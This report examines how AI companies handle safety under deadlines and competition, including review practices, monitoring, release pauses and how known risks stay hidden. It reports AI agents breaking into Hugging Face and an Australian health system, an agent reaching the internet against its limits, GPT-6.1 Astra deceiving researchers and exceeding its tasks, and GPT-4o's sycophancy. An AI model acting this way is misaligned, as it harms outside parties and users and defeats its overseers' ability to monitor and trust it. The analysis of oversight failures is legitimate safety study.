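For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Roles were often unclear, and one participant said that raising a new problem led to the question "Whose job is this?" Several said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority, which suggests that colleagues could have ignored the same concerns from a junior employee.

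Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers generally could not require changes before a launch, and product managers decided whether there was time and money for ethics work. Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when major changes were hard to make. The ethics workers relied on personal relationships, which were disrupted by frequent reorganisations that left one intern with three bosses in three months.

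Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He argued that small teams could not keep auditing every product. That is a fair point about capacity, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. In hazard analysis terms, the fairness team was a controller whose main control action was persuasion, and he had not given the team a chance to persuade him.

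More recent evidence shows some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly reported specialist jobs, formal procedures and internal oversight boards. But more than 120 of the studies, from across the whole period, mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

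That does not mean three-quarters of companies have the problem. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed may also differ from those who decline. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Much of this research concerns fairness and transparency, so it is weaker evidence about the teams at leading developers that test for dangerous abilities.

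Direct observation is rarer. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from the processes and resisted them. The researchers caution against generalising from one organisation, but the case shows that a review may never happen if the people who should ask for it do not think it applies to them.

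### When AI agents do the work

AI agents now write much of the code at leading AI developers, which changes what a human reviewer does. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can inspect before accepting it into the shared code. The best figures on how people review agents' pull requests come from public software projects.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and humans took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. These figures may understate human checking, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. They also cover proposed changes, so they do not show how many unreviewed changes were merged.

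When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that human involvement often means steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent is likely to share its assumptions about the problem, so a second person who wasn't involved would have a better chance of noticing a wrong assumption.

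It is also harder to tell who is responsible for an agent's change. The person who set the task, the person who approved the change, the team that owns the code and the team that supplies the agent could each assume that another had checked it. Public projects have started to write rules for this. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, keep a human involved and make someone accountable. Projects with such policies tend to have more disclosure and longer review discussions, although the policies may not be the cause.

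A rule like this settles whom to ask when something goes wrong, but does not ensure that that person understood the change. Nagappan and colleagues counted former employees because people who leave take their reasons for a design with them. An agent's reasons can be just as hard to recover if nobody records its work, even when the employee who approved the change is still at the company.

It is unclear how far these findings apply inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company can require a named reviewer for every change, which a volunteer project may struggle to do. But a company can also produce changes much faster than its staff can read them, as happened with Anthropic's training environments.

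### The case for separate teams

Merging teams may reduce the information lost between them, but people who work closely together also come to share mistakes that an independent team could catch.

Suppose a team's work contains 1,000 faults and its own checks catch 80% of them, leaving 200. If a second team also catches 80% and its blind spots are unrelated to the first team's, it finds 160 of those and leaves 40. If it has the same blind spots, it finds none of the 200. Real teams fall between these cases, so the value of a separate check depends on how differently the two teams think.

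Nagappan and colleagues divided their own research in this way. Murphy collected and processed the data, while the other two analysed it independently, to reduce the risk that their expectations would shape the result. Rismani and colleagues likewise suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds carry out the same hazard analysis and compare their lists, since each analyst's values and assumptions affect what they find. Outsiders can bring new ideas as well as catch mistakes. Conway noted that the major advances in compiler design came when university teams and then independent software companies entered a field that computer manufacturers had dominated.

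The Vista measures covered people who edited the code, not people who only reviewed it. The results therefore suggest that few people should build each component, but they are not evidence against having other people check it. At Uber, the head of operations was also the safety manager, which shows the danger of combining the two roles.

An independent testing team is of little use, however, without knowledge and access. The quality departments that Nahar and colleagues heard about were separate from the model teams but had never tested machine learning. An independent team also needs to know what the developers assumed, or it may test the wrong thing. Companies can share this information without merging the teams. Nahar and colleagues recommend that teams write down what they expect of each other's data and models, check automatically for changes in the data, and agree early on who will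 test the whole product.

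## How do deadlines and competition shape decisions to release or change a model?

Testing a whole product takes time. A team that holds back a release for more testing misses its deadline and may soon lose customers to a rival. The harm that testing might prevent is uncertain, comes later and falls largely on people outside the company. A manager can therefore have good reason to refuse a test that would benefit society as a whole.

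### Who pays for a delay

As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and a two-week check would catch such a fault four times out of five. The check would lower the chance of a harmful release by four percentage points. A released fault would cause $200 million of harm. The company would bear $40 million of this in refunds, repairs and lost business, including $10 million from the product team's own budget. Delaying the release for the check would cost the team $3 million in sales and cost users $1 million by making them wait for a better model.

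| Who is counting | Cost of the delay | Harm if the fault gets out | Expected harm the check prevents | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | $3 million | $10 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Whole company | $3 million | $40 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Society, including the company | $4 million | $200 million | $8 million | Yes |

The check would pay for itself only if the company had to bear at least $75 million of the harm. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would cost the company $6 million, that threshold rises to $150 million, or three-quarters of the harm. The delay would cost society little more than before, however, because most of the extra $3 million the company loses would go to the rival.

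Experience can also mislead the team. If it skips the check on ten such releases, it has about a 60% chance of never releasing a serious fault. It may then decide that the check was a waste of time, which is one way the normalisation of deviance can begin.

By the same arithmetic, even a company that cared equally about everyone should skip a check that caught only a tenth of serious faults, because the check would cost $4 million and prevent only $1 million of expected harm.

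### The GPT-4o update

In practice nobody knows the probabilities. The people deciding have test results, which may measure the wrong thing, and the impressions of colleagues who have used the model. In April 2025 these conflicted when OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes such updates by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

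Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests gave generally good results, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

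OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

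The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

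Training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, so an A/B test that measured whether it pleased them was a poor check on this update. The expert testers were a more independent check, but like the Challenger engineers, they had little data to support their doubts.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline or a rival in its account, so the idea that either one hurried the decision is a guess. The company could realistically have held the update until somebody found out what was bothering the testers.

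OpenAI has since changed its rule so that staff must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with deception, reliability, personality or hallucination (a model stating false things as fact) can block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

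### Changes to a live system

The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's review, but a change to a system prompt can skip review because it needs no training and can reach every user within minutes.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI also published Grok's system prompts.

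xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so it had about three months' warning that one person's edit could reach the public. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether haste, politics or loose access controls mattered most.

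In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. It said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt. The checks xAI had promised in May were aimed at employees' edits to the prompt, but this fault came from other code that determined which instructions Grok received. Publishing prompts helps outsiders find a bad change only after it has gone live.

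Requiring review for every change also delays urgent fixes. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair was itself a quick edit to a system prompt, and a slow approval process would have left the sycophantic model in place for longer. A company can reduce this conflict between speed and review by letting any engineer on duty restore a version that has already passed review, while requiring a second person to approve new instructions.

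### Models that no release check covers

A check at release does not cover a model that only employees use. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Only models that reach the "Critical" level also require safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

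*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told a press briefing on 29 September 2026 that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

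Chan did not tie his criticism to a specific case, but the companies' statements support part of it. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

Developers have good reason to switch off some safeguards in such a test, because they want to know what the model can do at its most dangerous and a filter that blocks hacking would hide that. But the system they test then differs from the one customers use. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the set-up and instructions of one of its products could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the usual rate in research tests. A good safety record among customers is therefore weak evidence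 that the same model is safe in a laboratory without that set-up.

Monitoring, by contrast, does not stop a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not cover every training run and use of models with tools. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

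That cost is part of the same asymmetry. Researchers benefit immediately from using a stronger model, while the damage from an escape may fall on another company, as it did on Hugging Face. Holding back a release does not remove this risk if staff keep using the model. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises more than 20 Axios interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. The interviewees were mainly concerned about unreleased models, which are usually more capable than public ones.

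### Commitments under competition

Before a deadline is close, a company can use a safety framework to decide what it will do. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, and some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival does so first.

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

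The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves little once a less careful rival has released something just as dangerous. This argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. It is much less convincing for accidents. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2%, so the second developer nearly doubles the danger. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident in this sense, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company.

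In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

Critics replied in November 2026 with a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (2026) that the organisers also cited the February decision.

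Anthropic reasonably argues that a company that pauses alone can lose the lead to a less careful one. But a company that won't pause until its rivals do gives them the same reason not to pause. Anthropic's argument also leaves out the value of a public promise to stop, which employees and outsiders can hold the company to when stopping is expensive. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said the company will not speed up training and deployment until it has enough confidence in their safety, which leaves the company to judge how much confidence is enough.

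Both sides could accept a pause that applied to everyone. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. President Trump, however, told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and so would not be "putting on brakes".

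### Releasing early and fixing faults

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", its term for releasing systems and improving their safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, who had just resigned from the company, attacked this approach in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

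Robinson acknowledged that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). But he objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

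A Chinese retelling of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more of Robinson's reasoning. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor meltdown. He proposed that AI companies borrow methods from those industries and that, before building much stronger models, they learn how to ensure a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He argued that staff were too busy rushing to consider major changes, so pressure for them would have to come from outside.

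OpenAI made its best defence in its 2025 account of the sycophancy update, where it argued that pre-launch tests will never catch everything and that real-world use helps staff spot subtle problems and learn what matters to users. After Robinson's essay appeared, a company spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

The disagreement depends largely on whether a developer can notice a failure and undo it before it does serious harm. With GPT-4o, OpenAI saw the problem within three days of starting the rollout and restored the old model, although it could not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed. In the Hugging Face case, however, the agents had already entered another company's systems by the time OpenAI detected the break-in. Robinson is right that trial and error suits failures that can be caught and undone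 in time much better than those that can't.

His comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well enough to list many of the ways it can fail, whereas AI developers often discover a new kind of misbehaviour only when a model shows it. More planning cannot fully make up for that. Extra layers of protection can also backfire, as Perrow warned. Robinson's proposal to learn more before building stronger models addresses the gap in understanding, but it would take an unknown amount of time, and a company that adopted it alone would face the competitive problem that Anthropic described.

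Releasing to a few users first is a possible compromise, but it works only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who liked it.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused work several times in 2026, although the asymmetry between delay and harm suggests that companies will rarely do so. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that experts estimated the computing cost of investigating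 the break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million.

This pause came after the harm, when OpenAI faced a public scandal and knew its system was insecure. The danger was by then immediate and OpenAI's own problem, so the pause is only modest evidence that a company will accept a delay to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release, is better evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and noted that the model had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required. A threshold written in advance therefore led to a delay before Astra was known to have hurt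 anyone, though the break-in a few weeks earlier may have made the decision easier.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. On 20 September, during training and testing, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, interpreted the incident as a sign that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

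The monitoring worked better than it had in July. The newspaper Beijing Business Today, summarising a report by OpenAI, wrote that an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. But according to 新智元's account of Robinson's essay, staff did not stop the run until two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority and the account is accurate, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

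The second pause covered internal development but left ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other developers running, so it delayed the company's research without interrupting its sales. The same newspaper reported that Anthropic had halted non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, which also slows other projects.

OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company made the decision after internal tests, in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

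This is the clearest case of the year in which OpenAI accepted a certain loss to avoid a possible harm. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, but this time it acted on what its researchers found. The evidence was also much stronger, since a model deceiving a researcher is harder to dismiss than a tone that feels slightly off. Waiting was easier for the company too, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that month.

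## How does risk known inside a company stay hidden?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers' warnings reached the people who decide on releases. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company gave those warnings as its reason. Knowledge of a danger often doesn't reach the people who make such decisions. Sometimes nobody examines the records that would reveal it, or someone notices it and tells no one. At other times, people who could act on a warning receive it and do nothing. People at every level of a company may also know about a danger while the company keeps it from regulators, customers and the press.

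Outsiders don't learn about the risk in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. Better monitoring helps a company whose staff are not looking for risks, though it does little when executives have already read the warning.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

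Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the officials. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, reconstructs the night almost minute by minute.

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and had some understanding that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, which he believed was meant to protect her privacy. The car's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, when it finished processing the rest of the car's data. At 3:45 a.m., a director who had looked at other data told an emergency channel of 77 employees that the car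 might have moved with the woman beneath it. This possibility was discussed at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people and by senior leaders at 6:45.

By then Cruise had spent the night countering news reports that blamed its car for the first collision. Just after midnight, before the communications team knew about the dragging, staff had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Senior leaders now decided not to change the company's public statement. According to one participant, they reasoned that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that afternoon and showing them a video that ended at impact. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to respond.

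On 3 October Cruise also briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The lawyers concluded that staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video in these briefings and then waited for questions. Staff did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three meetings. Employees "remained silent" about what the officials had likely missed, according to the report, as quoted in OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). NHTSA had asked beforehand what the car did after the impact and whether it could tell that a pedestrian was trapped.

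Cruise's employees point out that they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and that NHTSA received the full video within hours. But Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise did not correct the omission in a report ten days after the accident.

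Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It did not find that anyone had set out to deceive. Executives had focused on proving that another driver caused the crash, and told officials that part of the story.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and that Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, and required a plan for better crash reporting. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance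 programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, so losing the permit probably did Cruise more harm.

To settle the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. That is hard to reconcile with its own lawyers' finding ten months earlier. The lawyers were working for Cruise and its parent and had not heard the regulators' side, but Cruise also had a reason to accept the charge, since the agreement spared it a prosecution. The lawyers' conclusion is more believable for the briefings than for the written report, because a frozen video cannot explain an omission from a document.

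### What evidence would tell the cases apart

Each kind of silence occurred at some point in the Cruise case.

| What went wrong | At Cruise | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | The full video sat unseen for more than four hours | Access records showing that nobody opened the file |
| Someone saw and did not pass it on | An executive noticed in the mayor's office briefing that the car had moved again, and did not ask colleagues why | The person's notes or testimony, and no message to anyone else |
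| Someone passed it on and nobody acted | Safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and two executives decided the data did not justify it | A message to someone with authority, followed by a refusal or by no change |
| The company withheld it from outsiders | Staff told reporters that the car had stopped at once, after their leaders had learned otherwise | Internal messages showing what the speakers knew, set beside what they said |

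Evidence of who knew about a risk is seldom complete. More than 100 Cruise employees opened the database containing the contractor's photographs, but the records could not show whether any of them looked at them. Two interviewees remembered talk of the dragging on the overnight emergency call but could not identify who had taken part. Dated messages did more to establish who knew what, which is much harder to determine when a company keeps its discussions off the record.

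The decision about the fleet also shows why "not acted on" can be an unfair description. Vogt and his chief operating officer heard the engineers' concern, compared it with the fleet's overall safety record and said no. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. An investigator has to ask whether the refusal was reasonable given what the two executives knew, and can't determine that from a record of the refusal alone.

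### The emails at OpenAI

Executives who turn down a request for more monitoring can also keep later problems hidden, because nobody will be watching when something goes wrong.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the article, says the employees told the newspaper that OpenAI then added no security procedures. Two employees also described months of internal complaints about testing, which management had either dismissed or dealt with very slowly.

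OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some research and was strengthening the safeguards around research and testing.

The emails are good evidence that the concern reached people with authority, and the reply suggests they put the schedule first. OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run, which supports the complaint. The company also had a realistic alternative, since it extended that monitoring after the break-in.

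The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, because monitoring works only if staff respond to it, and they missed alerts between May and July. A warning about monitoring also does not show that the executives expected agents to attack another company. Reporters looked for ignored warnings after the attack, when the relevant ones were easy to pick out. Judging the executives fairly would require knowing what the employees asked for and how many similar warnings had not been followed by an incident.

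Outside researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron reported a flaw that would have let an attacker read all of the staff's internal chat messages. They said OpenAI at first objected to how they had tested its systems. Its head of information security later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. Wardle said he got no answer through the official reporting programme before he contacted people he knew at OpenAI, and that engineers then started work on the flaw.

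Wardle's account is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's assurance that the company acts on such reports at once. A reporting channel is not enough if the company acts on a report only when the researcher who sent it knows someone there. These are a few complaints, though, and researchers who received a prompt reply had less reason to talk to a newspaper.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who say that some staff raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Several former employees said they were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed this October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Their lack of surprise is weak evidence, much weaker than a dated message from 2022 would be, because people often remember an event as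 more predictable than it was.

### Three dismissals

Whether employees pass on a warning depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers.

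Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the break-in. He said that OpenAI's only explanation was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

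OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking up. It said that all three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

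Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated colleagues who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company or worked with outsiders. Written reasons for the dismissals and records of what each person shared or opened would also help. None of this is public, so it remains unclear why OpenAI dismissed them.

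The dismissals could still discourage other staff from speaking, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. If the company does not explain which contact with an evaluator is legitimate and which breaches confidence, cautious employees will avoid even legitimate contact. Outside investigators would then lose the people best able to tell them which records to ask for. The three former employees warned that their colleagues were already becoming more reluctant to speak. That is plausible, but they are not neutral witnesses, and it is hard to measure how many people have stopped speaking.

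### Misleading people with true statements

The video that Cruise showed reporters was genuine, but it misled them because it ended too soon. An AI company can mislead people in much the same way by sharing test results that are accurate but incomplete.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on any one test, and its developer runs ten independent tests. The chance that the model looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The developer could publish only that result without stating anything false, and readers would learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe. They need to know how many tests the developer ran and how it chose which to report. A developer can make selective reporting much harder by publishing its list of tests before running them.

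Developers usually describe their safety tests in a report on each model, and risks can stay hidden when that report is late or missing. If it comes out weeks after the model, customers have already begun to rely on the model without it. If no report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests went badly or never took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that it is "vital" for companies to test models before release and publish the results, according to a letter to him from the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan.

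An average can hide the failures that matter most. A model that behaves acceptably in 99.9% of 100,000 test tasks still fails in 100 of them. If those failures are rude replies scattered at random, the average is a fair summary. But all 100 could be attempts to break into other computers, made during the 200 tasks on which the model got stuck. The model would then have attempted a break-in in 50% of the tasks where it got stuck, and the average would still be 99.9%. A useful report would give the worst categories separately and describe the most serious individual failures.

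Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 found a behaviour that an average score would barely reflect. In one of every 4,000 training attempts, the model made the excuse that its surroundings were simulated. At that rate, a million attempts would include 250 cases. Anthropic published the figure, so outsiders can judge how much it matters.

The clearest documented example from 2026 of outsiders learning late about a danger is OpenAI's delay in reporting a breach in Australia. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it that the company's agents had been inside the country's national health-care system.

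The number does not show how long OpenAI knew. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the known cases of agents breaking containment belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June. If the Australian breach was among them, OpenAI sent the notice between late July and late September, after it had discovered the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July. By then the company was searching old logs, and it eventually went back to January. Staff may have found the breach on day 80 and reported it promptly, in which case nobody had been looking for most of that time, or they may have found it on day 20, in which case OpenAI withheld it for two months. A notice to a victim should include the date on which an employee first recognised the breach, so that the victim can tell which happened.

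### Agreements not to criticise

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Such an agreement can keep a danger hidden because it covers any criticism, even criticism that reveals no trade secrets. It also binds former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to talk because they no longer have a job to lose.

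After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In June, a group of current and former staff, whose organisers included former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics" to stop workers voicing concerns, according to a New York Times account quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

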